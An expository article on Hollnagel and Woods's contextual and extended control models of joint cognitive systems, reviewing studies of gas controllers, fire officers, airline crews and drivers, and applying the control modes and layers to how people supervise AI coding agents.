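# Layered control models of joint cognitive systems and the oversight of AI agents

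## Joint cognitive systems, control loops and AI agents

Cognitive systems engineering is the study of how people and machines together control a process, such as the operation of a nuclear reactor or the descent of an airliner. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two human factors researchers, developed its main ideas in the early 1980s and explained them at length in two books, published in 2005 and 2006. The first book contains two models of control. One describes how orderly control is at a given moment, and the other describes the several control loops that run at once. Researchers have applied the models to airline crews and fire officers, among others.

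An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Agents present a new form of an old problem in the field, because the person in charge is responsible for work that often happens faster than anyone can read it.

### People and machines as one unit

Hollnagel defines a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. The 2005 book defines a cognitive system more formally, as one that learns from what has happened to it and adjusts what it does in pursuit of "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of both books). This means roughly that it can hold some order against drift and disturbance. Baxter gives examples in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011). A person alone is a cognitive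 system but not a joint one, while a person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so is a group of two people.

Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund (2002), in *The Control Of Unpredictable Systems*, draw the boundary between the joint cognitive system and the process according to the purpose of the analysis, because they define a joint cognitive system by what it does rather than how it is built. An AI agent and its tools could therefore count as a joint cognitive system with no person in it. To study supervision, an analyst has to draw a wider boundary that includes the agent's supervisor, the person who directs it, watches it and can stop it.

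In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) argued for studying the operator and the machine together. They objected that research on man-machine systems worked mainly at the physical and physiological level, although the operator's job had become planning and adjusting. They pointed out that the operator works with a model of the machine, and that the designer builds an image of the operator into the machine. Examining either one alone would miss a bad match between the two. In a passage that *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017) reproduces, they called machines "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems, but had no doubt that the man-machine system as a whole was one. By 2005 they had three grounds for the approach, which Bade lists: the growing complexity of systems made of people and technology, the failures that followed from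 clumsy use of new technology, and the limits of theories that treated a person as a processor of incoming information.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods examined what happens when designers attend only to the machine. He imagined a computer consultant of a kind then popular. The user starts a session, the machine asks for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers judge the machine by whether its solutions are usually correct. The user is left to fetch the data and filter out the bad solutions.

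Woods thought this a poor arrangement. The user is responsible and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods saw a danger that users would either reject everything or stop exercising judgement. Filtering solutions also takes expertise, which people may lose if they stop practising it. He concluded that the user and machine together might do no better than the machine alone, or even worse. He quotes a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program tries to do the whole job itself and leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to fix them does not know why the program placed anything where it did, and must rethink the problem from the beginning. A developer who inherits an agent's almost-working code faces much the same problem.

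The consultant was hypothetical, so this is mainly an argument about design, and Woods conceded that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. An analysis he had made with Sorkin gave the argument some formal support. It treated an automated monitor and a person as two decision makers in series. The monitor's output quickly lost value to the person if the monitor was biased towards or against reporting an event, even when it was a sensitive detector, so a joint system can perform poorly even when one of its components is good.

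### The control cycle

Hollnagel and Woods describe control as a cycle. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applies this cycle to an airliner. The crew act on their current understanding of the situation. Their actions change the process, here the flight of the aircraft, as do outside disturbances such as a shift in the wind. The crew then use feedback on what has happened to revise their understanding, which directs their next action.

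The idea comes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a cycle of active search, in which what people already know guides what they look for, and what they find changes what they know. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people can in principle detect only what they know to be possible, and in practice only what they expect. A supervisor who believes that a machine is taking care of something has little reason to look at it.

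Feedback control corrects a deviation after it has appeared, while feedforward control acts in advance on a prediction of what will happen. Hollnagel (2024) mentions a person walking through an unfamiliar city to find a hotel. The walker would be using feedback control if they turned round after noticing that the house numbers were rising when they should be falling. They would be using feedforward control if they studied a map before setting out, saw that the only bridge was to the north, and headed north at once.

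Most people would use both feedforward and feedback, with good reason. Johansson and colleagues argue that control by feedforward alone would require perfect knowledge of every possible disturbance, which nobody has. They base this on W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety from cybernetics, by which a regulator needs at least as many different responses as the process has ways of varying. The weakness of feedback is that it comes after the event. Hollnagel notes that human performance gets worse when feedback arrives late, and that managers and government regulators may wait months or years for theirs.

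Johansson and colleagues also cite the fundamental regulator paradox. A regulator's task is to remove variation, but variation is also its main source of information about how well it is working, so the better it works, the less information it has about how to improve. The supervisor of an agent that seldom fails probably has a similar problem, with few chances to learn what the agent's failures look like.

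Both models build on this cycle. The contextual control model (COCOM) describes how orderly control is. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) lists its four control modes as scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic, ranging from near-random action to action based on prediction.

The extended control model (ECOM) locates control in four loops that run at the same time. The targeting loop sets goals. The monitoring loop makes plans and checks the state of the whole system against them. The regulating loop carries out the plans, and the tracking loop makes moment-to-moment corrections. In Woltjer and colleagues' cockpit examples, these loops correspond to heading for the destination, monitoring the flight path, reducing speed in advance and adjusting speed.

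### How an AI agent works and where a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program checks that text for requested actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out each action and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, the program reaches some limit, or a person stops it.

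When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the model might first request to run the test. The program runs it and returns the error message. The model then requests the file named in the message, proposes an edit, and requests another test run. If the test still fails, the model uses the new error message to propose another edit.

This loop fits the control cycle fairly well, though the comparison is an interpretation. The accumulated text corresponds to current understanding, the tool request to the action, and the returned result to the feedback. Within a session the agent changes its behaviour based on what has happened, so it seems to meet Hollnagel's definition of a cognitive system. The agent also depends heavily on what its tools return. If a command damages something that no later command inspects, the damage never appears in the accumulated text.

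The supervisor's part takes several forms:

- **Setting the task.** The supervisor states the goal and the limits, and may also restrict which files or tools the agent can use.
- **Reviewing a plan.** The agent writes out what it intends to do, and the supervisor corrects or accepts this before the work starts.
- **Approving actions.** The program pauses before an action and shows a permission prompt, a request that a person approve that one action.
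- **Interrupting.** The supervisor watches the work as it happens and stops or redirects the agent.
- **Checking results.** The supervisor reads the finished work, tests it, and sends it back or repairs it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found much the same activities when they interviewed 17 working developers who were experienced users of software agents. They identified at least four forms of oversight, which they call a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the list may well be incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main correction to earlier research is that much of the work of oversight comes before the agent has done anything.

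Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, add waiting, an activity that is easy to overlook. They watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and then asked them to draw how they worked. Some drew a separate stage in which the agent ran while they did something else. One planned the next task, another sometimes watched YouTube, and a third read the agent's output on and off and stopped the agent when something seemed badly wrong.

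Park and colleagues also studied discussions on Reddit. In the first 30 threads they coded, 366 of 1,114 excerpts concerned reviewing finished work and 73 concerned monitoring work in progress. These figures reflect what people write about, which is weak evidence of how they spend their time. But like the interviews, they suggest that much supervision happens after the agent has stopped.

In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) draw the person and the machine as separate halves of a loop, which neither of Hollnagel and Woods's models does. They mark three points on the loop: where the operator can receive information, decide, and affect the process. This is a useful supplement for studying the oversight of AI agents. A permission prompt clearly gives the supervisor a chance to act, but if it shows only a single command, it may not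 give them enough information to decide.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "oversight" from "control", which writers on AI policy often treat as synonyms, and uses "supervision" for the two together. In this usage, control is operational, happens before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the fact, and it often serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, as when an alarm flags odd behaviour and somebody can then intervene in time.

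By these definitions, setting limits on an agent's tools and approving its actions are control, and checking finished work is oversight. Watching an agent while ready to stop it combines the two, since the watching is what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight and the stopping is control. They accept that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated process with outside oversight, or as one system with a person inside its control loop. Drawing the boundary of a joint cognitive system involves the same choice.

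Manheim and Homewood's vocabulary clashes with Hollnagel and Woods's in one place. When a supervisor reads finished code, finds a fault and sends the agent back to fix it, Manheim and Homewood would call this oversight, while Hollnagel and Woods would call it feedback control, because their "control" covers correction after the event as well as prevention.

Manheim and Homewood's most useful argument is that human control fails when harm arrives in less time than a person needs to understand the situation and react. This kind of tempo mismatch, in which a lower loop acts faster than the loop above it can observe, decide and intervene, is not new. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance, which works because they know the system thoroughly.

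Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of the changes language models make to complex software is not meaningful, since even the developers often do not understand what a change will do. That seems right for subtle effects but too strong as a general rule. The developers in Park and colleagues' study sometimes caught an agent going wrong while it worked, though the errors they caught were the sort visible on a quick read.

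### Applications of the two models to AI agents

A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that codes sessions with AI agents using either of Hollnagel and Woods's models. The closest is Park and colleagues' study, which reworks the five stages of Thomas Sheridan's account of human supervisory control into seven. The researchers introduced Sheridan's stages to the developers before asking for their diagrams, which may have biased the results towards his framework. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) uses the contextual control model, but to describe human skill.

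The following sections therefore use the two models to interpret AI agents, but do not test the models. A proper test looks feasible. Lindbom and colleagues divided recordings of fire officers' exercises into time intervals and assigned each interval a control mode, and researchers could do the same with an agent's log. The supervisor's control mode would be harder to determine, because it depends partly on things that a recording does not show, such as how much time people feel they have and how many goals they are pursuing. Lindbom and colleagues had to collect this information by questionnaire, and an agent's log would not contain it either.

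## A gas-network experiment and the four control modes

Hollnagel set out the contextual control model in a 1993 book on human reliability. He was dissatisfied with models in which an operator works through a fixed sequence of mental steps, because they did not explain how flexibly people work or how much their situation changes. In his model, operators choose each action to suit the situation and their abilities. Hollnagel attributed any regular patterns in their actions to their goals and surroundings.

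Competence limits what an operator can choose. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001) explain that Hollnagel divided competence into an activity set and a template set. The activity set contains the actions the operator can carry out and that make sense in the circumstances. The template set contains the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that guide the choice among them. The context, or circumstances of the work, affects how much of this competence the operator can use. For example, a controller may know an excellent procedure for falling gas pressure but have no time to follow it.

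Hollnagel thought of control as a continuous range, from almost none to a great deal, and named four modes along it. Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book tells them apart by four criteria, which Lindbom and colleagues reproduce:

| Control mode | Goals | Time the person feels they have | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
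| Tactical | Several, within limits | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, in competition | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

In the strategic mode, a gas controller might store gas in the morning because a cold evening is coming. In the tactical mode, the controller would follow the usual procedure for a rise in demand. In the opportunistic mode, the controller responds to whatever stands out, such as the loudest alarm. People also work this way on purpose when they try things out to understand an unfamiliar problem, and Hollnagel called this explorative control. In the scrambled mode, the controller's next action is unpredictable, and the controller may be close to panic.

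In 1993 Hollnagel treated the control modes as a scale from bad to good, calling strategic control "the ideal to strive for". By 2005 he and Woods no longer ranked the modes and held that the right one depends on the situation. They expected ordinary work to mix the opportunistic and tactical modes.

### Why perceived time matters

The control mode depends mainly on subjectively available time, or how much time people feel they have. This is affected partly by the real time left and the pace of the process, but also by the person's competence, the support they can expect from their organisation and the design of the displays. Two controllers who each have ten minutes left may therefore work in different modes.

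Feeling short of time can also lead to a cycle of errors. Suppose a controller who already feels out of time opens the wrong valve. The goal is now further away and less time remains, so the controller feels even more hurried and is more likely to make another bad choice. A correct action instead brings the goal closer, so the controller feels less rushed and can start to plan again.

### Balancing a simulated gas network

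Stanton and colleagues wanted to know whether observers could recognise the four modes in real behaviour, and whether people move through them in order. They recruited 96 people in 24 teams of four, trained them for an hour, then had each team run a simulated gas network for about another hour.

Each participant managed one of four areas. Gas flowed into an area through a regulator, and customers' demand could change at any moment, which participants learned only afterwards. They had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar, preferably near 10, and finish the day with as much gas stored as at the start. Changing the total flow into the network carried a heavy financial penalty, which rewarded coordination because the cheapest response to a shortage in one area was often for another area to take less.

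Half the teams shared a room. Members of the other teams each worked in a separate place, with telephones and a video link. Half of each group used a "virtual" interface and the rest used an "abstract" one, which made six teams in each of the four conditions. The virtual interface was a three-dimensional picture of pipes, valves and a gas holder. The abstract interface reduced the network to six measures at the corners of a hexagon. A regular green hexagon marked the ideal, and a red one changed shape to show the predicted state at the end of the day.

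One researcher then watched the recordings and assigned a control mode to each minute. Altogether the teams changed mode 280 times, roughly once every five minutes:

| Pair of modes | Changes to the less orderly mode | Changes to the more orderly mode |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | 2 | 0 |
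| Tactical and scrambled | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | 0 | 0 |

Only five changes skipped a mode, two from strategic to opportunistic and three from tactical to scrambled. Stanton and colleagues concluded that people move through the modes in order, as Hollnagel had predicted. They also reported that control did not steadily deteriorate over the session, since teams often recovered. Teams did often recover within the three lower modes, but they returned to the strategic mode less often. They left it 19 times and entered it from another mode only five times, so most periods in it must have come at the start of a session or after a stretch without interaction.

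Teams that worked apart showed poorer control than teams that shared a room, but in different ways depending on the interface. Separated teams with the hexagons spent less time in the tactical mode than shared-room teams with either interface. Separated teams with the pictures spent more time in the scrambled mode than teams that shared a room.

The recordings suggest why. In some sessions the separated participants said nothing to each other for the first several minutes, and they tended to make decisions alone. The hexagons gave them less to search for on the screen, which should have freed time for planning, but they seldom used it to discuss what to do next. If the red hexagon then became badly distorted, they had to react. In the shared rooms, some people coordinated, others did the calculations, and teammates helped anyone who was struggling.

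Some of this difference may come from what the coder could see. A coder who works from video recognises planning mainly because people talk about it, and people in one room talk more. Four people each planning silently could have looked as though they were only reacting. The coder could also see which teams were apart, so may have expected less of them.

### Do people really move through the modes in order?

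The transitions are clearly not random. None of the 45 exits from the scrambled mode led directly to the tactical mode. About 18 would have if teams leaving the scrambled mode had gone to each of the other modes in proportion to how often teams entered it overall.

But almost any ordered scale would produce a similar table. If someone recorded every minute whether a room was cold, cool, warm or hot, the record would contain hardly any jumps from cold to warm, because the temperature changes little in a minute. The control modes are also bands on a single range, from reacting to planning. The result therefore shows that a team's control usually changes gradually from one minute to the next, but not that there are four modes rather than three or seven. The coder also knew the order of the modes, and someone who codes a tape from beginning to end may hesitate to record a large jump.

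Stanton and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They suggested that they saw no moves between the strategic and scrambled modes either because nothing in the task changed fast enough or because of their coding scheme. Their prediction was also rather loose, because they allowed for direct moves between the tactical and scrambled modes in the introduction but counted three such moves as exceptions in the results.

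A better test would include a sudden shock, and Rauffet, Said and colleagues (2020) came close to running one in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*. Twenty male students, aged 18 to 21, managed the fuel tanks of a simulated aircraft in three seven-minute runs. Three minutes into each run, a long pump failure made the task harder. The researchers assigned one mode to the period before the failure and one to the period after it. By a count from their transition table, the mode changed in 30 cases, and nine of these changes skipped at least one mode, including all four changes out of the strategic mode.

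Rauffet and colleagues nevertheless thought their results fitted a step-by-step progression, mainly because most moves out of the tactical mode went to a neighbouring one. The students may have passed through the missing modes within a period, so the experiment does not refute Stanton and colleagues. But it suggests that the proportion of skipped modes, under 2% in one study and 30% in the other, depends heavily on how long the intervals are and how sudden the change is. The two studies also measured different things. Rauffet and colleagues inferred the mode from the fuel levels, so a student who let a tank run far too low counted as scrambled even if he had been thinking carefully.

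The evidence that coders can recognise the modes is also weaker than it looks. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.793. Rank correlation measures whether two people put the minutes in a similar order, so it would stay high even if one of them consistently chose a mode one step above the other's. A measure of exact agreement would have been more informative.

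Of the 96 participants, 73 were students, about half had no engineering experience, and the researchers had to introduce team members to each other. An hour of training gives people few templates to draw on, so the time these teams spent in each mode is weak evidence about professional controllers. Working apart might also do less harm to teams whose members already know how the others think. Stanton and colleagues recommended that future studies use more established teams.

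### Evidence that time pressure changes the mode

The gas experiment did not vary how much time the teams had, so it could not test the most important causal claim in the model. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues (2005) gave 16 students 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to repair the timetable of a small imaginary airline after a disruption. After each run, the students rated their own control mode on a ten-point scale. They gave higher, more strategic ratings with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3.

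A higher control mode did not always produce a better timetable. Some of the poorer solutions came from students who had only three minutes and rated themselves as tactical. Feigh and colleagues suggest that these students tried to do more planning than they had time for. This fits Hollnagel and Woods's later view that the best mode depends on the situation, although self-ratings from 16 people are weak evidence for it.

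Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich found a similar pattern in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). Thirty-seven people played an air traffic control game over three sessions, at four levels of difficulty. Harder levels made players feel they had fewer mental resources to spare, and players who felt this way planned less. Statistically, this feeling accounted for at least part of the effect of difficulty on control mode. Performance fell when players tried to plan ahead despite feeling stretched.

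This is the most direct support so far for Hollnagel's claim that the control mode depends on perception as well as the objective situation. However, the players reported both their resources and their control mode in questionnaires, so a general sense of coping well could have raised both answers. Kim and colleagues also measured mental resources in general, which is a broader concept than available time. They note that the model's mechanisms have still been validated only to a limited extent, 25 years after Stanton and colleagues' test.

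### A protocol for rating teams

Lindbom and colleagues tried to make the coding less dependent on one observer's overall impression. Their evaluator checks four things in each five-minute interval: how widely the team seeks information, whether it compares alternatives, whether it follows a known procedure, and whether something conspicuous, such as a ringing telephone, interrupts its plans. Each observation points to one or more control modes. For example, a team that seeks only the information it needs at that moment scores as opportunistic on that measure.

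After the session, the team fills out a questionnaire together, with questions such as whether they could predict what would happen. The evaluator converts the answers into modes in the same way, splitting the point when an answer fits several modes. The evaluator then adjusts the scores so that the longer questionnaire doesn't outweigh the observations, and assigns each interval the mode with the highest total.

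The researchers tried this on two groups of eleven fire officers, who practised supporting a commander at a plane crash and then at a truck accident involving hazardous goods. In one interval of the crash exercise, the first group sought only information it needed immediately and sent extra fire engines without discussing alternatives, but it used the right staff procedures. With the questionnaire added, the opportunistic mode scored 0.92 and the next highest, tactical, scored 0.45.

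In the next five minutes, communication within the group broke down and the group sought no information. The scrambled mode now scored 0.56, the tactical 0.45 and the opportunistic 0.42, so the evaluator recorded a fall to scrambled control. The questionnaire did not contribute to this change, because one set of answers covered both intervals. The evaluator could also observe only two of the four indicators, so there is very little evidence that the group lost control.

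In the crash exercise, the first group fluctuated around the opportunistic mode and fell into the scrambled mode three times, while the second group stayed in the tactical mode throughout. Both groups were mostly tactical in the truck exercise. The instructors also judged the second group to be better, and thought that both groups did better the second time.

Still, the groups did not face equal conditions. The people playing the outside world put more pressure on a group that was coping well. The first group also had to answer its first questionnaire in English, which it found difficult, and that session had the lowest ratings. Lindbom and colleagues did not test whether two evaluators would agree, or whether higher modes led to better outcomes for the people being rescued. They did not consider the protocol ready for general use.

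Another difficulty is that five-minute intervals may miss many changes of mode, since the teams in the gas experiment changed mode about that often. Lindbom and colleagues chose five minutes because a team needs time to seek information and compare options, and because longer intervals could miss such changes. Berglund (2012) later applied the protocol to healthcare teams, and other researchers have rated the control modes of airline crews.

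### Designing tools for different modes

Designers can use the modes to think about what a person needs at a given moment, even if the boundaries between the modes are uncertain. Feigh and Pritchett's *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations* does this for airline operations managers, who each oversee a region or fleet with perhaps 40 to 50 departures an hour. A manager may consult colleagues and compare several ways of dealing with a late aircraft on a quiet day, but simply run the whole fleet an hour late on a bad one.

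Most decision aids suit the quiet day. They calculate an "optimal" solution, but the manager must have time to describe the problem to the computer and check the answer. Feigh and Pritchett proposed a system with three settings:

- In the strategic setting, the manager can generate many solutions and compare them by measures such as stranded passengers or cost, giving each measure a chosen weight.
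- The tactical setting guides the manager through the standard procedure, checks the result, and gives a warning when the procedure no longer applies.
- In the opportunistic setting, the screen highlights the flight in most trouble and lets the manager delay or cancel it with one click. The computer then checks that choice against a few minimum requirements.

They offered no setting for the scrambled mode because they regarded the opportunistic mode as the lowest that a tool could support. They also expected managers in the tactical mode to dismiss computer solutions they did not understand. They suggested that a slightly worse but more transparent solution might be more useful, as it probably would have been for the engineer in Woods's circuit-layout example.

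Feigh and Pritchett planned to let managers switch between the settings themselves. Ideally the computer would do it, but in their earlier experiment, mouse use had not reliably indicated a person's control mode. Designers of AI agents would probably have the same difficulty telling careful approvals from hurried ones by the supervisor's clicks. Feigh and Pritchett had not yet tested a prototype with managers when they described the design. *Modeling Work for Cognitive Work Support System Design in Operational Control Centers* uses the modes more modestly, to organise observations of how such managers work.

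### One supervisor in four modes

An invented example shows how the modes might look when someone supervises an AI agent. A developer has asked a coding agent to move a company's customer records to a new database.

With a free afternoon, she works in the strategic mode. She wants the records to arrive intact, the website to stay up, and her colleagues to be able to undo the change. She thinks about where the agent is likely to go wrong, gives it only a copy of the data, and decides in advance which results would make her stop.

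If she has an hour, she might work in the tactical mode and follow her team's checklist. She reads the agent's plan, compares the number of records before and after a trial run, and looks through each changed file. This works well as long as the checklist covers the mistakes the agent makes.

Ten minutes before a meeting, she is in the opportunistic mode. She deals with the red error messages and approves any permission prompt that resembles one she approved earlier. She doesn't check files that produce no errors, even if the agent has changed them badly.

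Then the website goes down, and she falls into the scrambled mode. The agent proposes repairs faster than she can read them. She rejects one, accepts the next because it mentions the database, and types an instruction that contradicts her previous one. The agent acts on it and produces new errors, which leave her with even less time. If she stops the agent and takes the website offline, customers will have to wait, but the situation will stop changing while she works out what happened.

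## A model of car driving and the four control layers

A single control mode cannot fully describe someone controlling several things at once. For example, a driver may steer calmly and skilfully with no idea where they are. The extended control model therefore gives each of its four layers its own control cycle. The layers appeared in a model of driving in 2003, before Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book.

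*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) describes the results of a project at the car maker Saab. Cars were acquiring automated functions that drivers had to cooperate with and sometimes compete with. Engineers needed a way to describe what driver and car did together. Task analyses didn't help much, since they had produced lists of up to 1,700 subtasks with no principle for organising them.

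### What it means to be in control of a car

Hollnagel and colleagues treated the driver and the car as one joint cognitive system. They defined this system as being in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. They explained that the first part of the definition refers to the ability to prevent unexpected conditions. This excludes a driver who dozes off on an empty road and is lucky, though the literal wording would include that driver. The ability is hard to observe on an uneventful trip, because a careful driver and a lucky one may have the same record.

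They also separated driving well, which is mostly about safety, from achieving the purpose of the trip, which is mostly about efficiency. A driver can do one without the other, for example by driving safely to the wrong town.

### The four layers

In the **tracking layer**, the driver makes moment-to-moment corrections to keep the car's speed, lane position and distance from other vehicles where they should be. This is feedback control, as when the car drifts left and the driver steers slightly right. Skilled drivers make these corrections with little effort and hardly notice them.

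The **regulating layer** carries out the plan step by step and sets target values for the tracking layer. To overtake a lorry, a driver chooses a higher speed and a position in the next lane, and the tracking layer holds both. Regulating is mostly feedback control with some anticipation, and it requires the driver's attention.

On the **monitoring layer**, the driver plans the trip and keeps track of the fuel, the car's condition and location, traffic, hazards and road signs. If the fuel is low, the driver might plan a stop, and taking the exit is then a task for the regulating layer. The monitoring layer uses both feedback and feedforward control.

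The **targeting layer** sets and revises the goals, such as the destination and the arrival time. It works by feedforward, since the driver chooses a goal in advance. Drivers judge their progress towards it only loosely, for example by estimating the distance left. A landmark or a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are may prompt them to do so.

Hollnagel and colleagues compared the layers on five characteristics:

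| Layer | Type of control | Demand on attention | How often it occurs | Typical duration | Automation in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Feedforward | High, concentrated | Seldom, mostly before the trip | Minutes | Low |
| Monitoring | Feedback and feedforward | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Regularly for the car, continuously for traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole trip | Low |
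| Regulating | Feedback and feedforward | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Very often in town, less often in the country | One second to one minute | Medium |
| Tracking | Feedback | None | Continuously | Under one second | High |

The durations do not rise steadily from the bottom layer to the top, since targeting takes only minutes. Those minutes probably refer to choosing a goal, which then governs the rest of the drive. However, Hollnagel and colleagues also wrote that targeting often covers an extended period, so they may not have settled this point.

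The tracking layer's attention entry applies only to skilled drivers. A learner may have to concentrate on staying in the lane and have little attention left for road signs.

Automation in 2003 was mostly on the faster layers, where the work is continuous and the target values are clear. Interpreted in these terms, a coding agent that writes its own plan would also be working on the monitoring layer.

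### Why the layers must run at the same time

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon had already divided driving into a strategic level for planning the trip, a tactical level for manoeuvres and an operational level for handling the car. He wanted a model that would allow "control to switch from one level to the other" at suitable moments. Hollnagel and colleagues took this to mean that control operates on only one level at a time.

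They saw the same limitation in Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as ordinary steering, happens without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a familiar situation, and knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning about an unfamiliar one.

Hollnagel and colleagues objected that people and machines routinely pursue several goals at once. A driver may hold the car in its lane and overtake while thinking about fuel and arrival time, and some of the car's automated functions run while the driver acts. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore required a model of driving to allow control on several levels at the same time and to describe driver and car as one system.

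The criticism of Michon may be too strong, because it rests on one reading of a single sentence, which could instead be about where information or attention goes. His levels can certainly be made to run together. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) based the model in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* on Michon's levels. In their model, the strategy level passes criteria for route and speed down to the manoeuvring level, which passes back information such as the expected time of arrival.

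*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) cites an argument by Hoc and Amalberti that Rasmussen's scheme and the contextual control model describe different aspects of control, and that the contextual control model concerns how reactive or proactive people are. The extended control model also seems to describe a different aspect from Rasmussen's scheme, because its layers classify activities by what they control. A commuter may choose the usual destination out of habit, while a learner changes lanes by reciting rules. An analyst could reasonably use both Rasmussen's scheme and the extended control model on the same drive.

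### How disturbances move between layers

Goals and target values generally pass down the layers and feedback usually passes up, so the layers affect one another. Hollnagel and colleagues thought a major advantage of their model was that it shows how a disturbance on one layer can spread to others. Their two examples, a new arrival time and the intervention of a safety system, are easier to follow with some invented detail.

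Suppose a driver learns that a meeting will start half an hour early. On the targeting layer, the driver sets an earlier arrival time. On the monitoring layer, the driver sees that the old plan is too slow, drops a fuel stop and chooses the motorway. On the regulating layer, the driver sets a higher speed and overtakes cars they would otherwise have followed. On the tracking layer, the driver makes the same kinds of correction as before, but at a higher speed and with less room. The trip has become more dangerous even if the driver steers as well as ever, so an investigator who examined only the last few seconds before a crash could easily miss the cause.

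A disturbance can also start in the tracking layer, the lowest of the four. Suppose the driver brakes on a wet road and the anti-lock system intervenes. The driver then responds on the regulating layer by choosing a lower speed and leaving more room. If the car slides badly, the driver may also reconsider the plan and take a road that is less likely to be icy.

The model doesn't specify how large a disturbance must be to reach the next layer, or how long this takes. Reaching the next layer also depends on somebody noticing the disturbance. Monkhouse and colleagues describe a radar sensor blocked by packed snow. If neither the car nor the driver detects the blockage, the driver has no reason to make a new plan, even though the car can no longer reliably sense the vehicles ahead.

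### Control on all four layers

Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that effective control means being in control on all levels at the same time, and that control is ineffective when it is lost in one or more of the loops. They offered no data for this, and it is best understood as a definition. To test it, researchers would need to measure control on each layer, separately measure the success of the trip, and check whether the two are correlated.

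The definition would probably be too strong as an empirical claim. Drivers look away from the road briefly and still arrive safely, and people who are lost often drive well. The definition is more useful as a checklist, because it directs attention to layers an analyst might otherwise ignore. Someone who studies only lane keeping, for example, would never discover that the driver was lost.

The Saab project proposed observable signs of lost control, graded as mild, serious or severe and tied to particular measurements, but the 2003 paper includes no results from using them. Woltjer and colleagues came closer to a test by coding the layers from recordings of airline crews and comparing the results with experts' ratings.

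Kristoffer Andersson and Gábor Szaló used a similarly strict criterion in their master's thesis, *In the middle of the Loop, Adjusted-ECOM* (2015). They divided the tasks on each layer between a driver and an automated system, and counted the whole driver-vehicle system as out of the loop if either could not supply the inputs its tasks needed. They tried this with professional truck drivers in a simulator and reported that they could specify when and why a driver was out of the loop. This is more informative than calling a driver inattentive, but it doesn't show that every such lapse makes driving less safe.

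### What adaptive cruise control changes

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows the car when necessary to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. Young, in *Driving automation*, contrasts it with ordinary cruise control, which only adjusts the throttle. Adaptive cruise control also relieves the driver of judging the speed of the vehicle ahead and deciding whether to respond. In the extended control model, it takes over part of the tracking layer and a small part of the regulating layer.

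Hollnagel and colleagues recommended assessing a new function first at the layer it is meant to support, then looking for effects on the others. *A General Conceptual Framework for Modelling Behavioural Effects of Driver Support Functions* (Engström and Hollnagel, 2007) applied the layers to functions ranging from anti-lock brakes to communication and entertainment. It included functions unrelated to driving because drivers also use these in the car, and functions can conflict with one another.

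Monkhouse and colleagues analysed adaptive cruise control in more detail, using Michon's three levels. Their manoeuvring level covers roughly what the extended control model divides into monitoring and regulating. For each driving task, they asked who does it, who monitors it, and who could notice danger and act in time. With adaptive cruise control on, the car follows the vehicle ahead, but the driver and the car share the monitoring. The driver keeps all the other manoeuvring tasks and the whole strategy level.

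Sharing control with the automation is difficult, for example, when another car cuts into the gap and brakes. The driver can often see this coming and slow down gently. The automation responds later and may need to brake harder than its designers allow, in which case the driver has to step in. A driver who hands over the work of keeping a distance therefore has to predict both the traffic and the automation's response to it.

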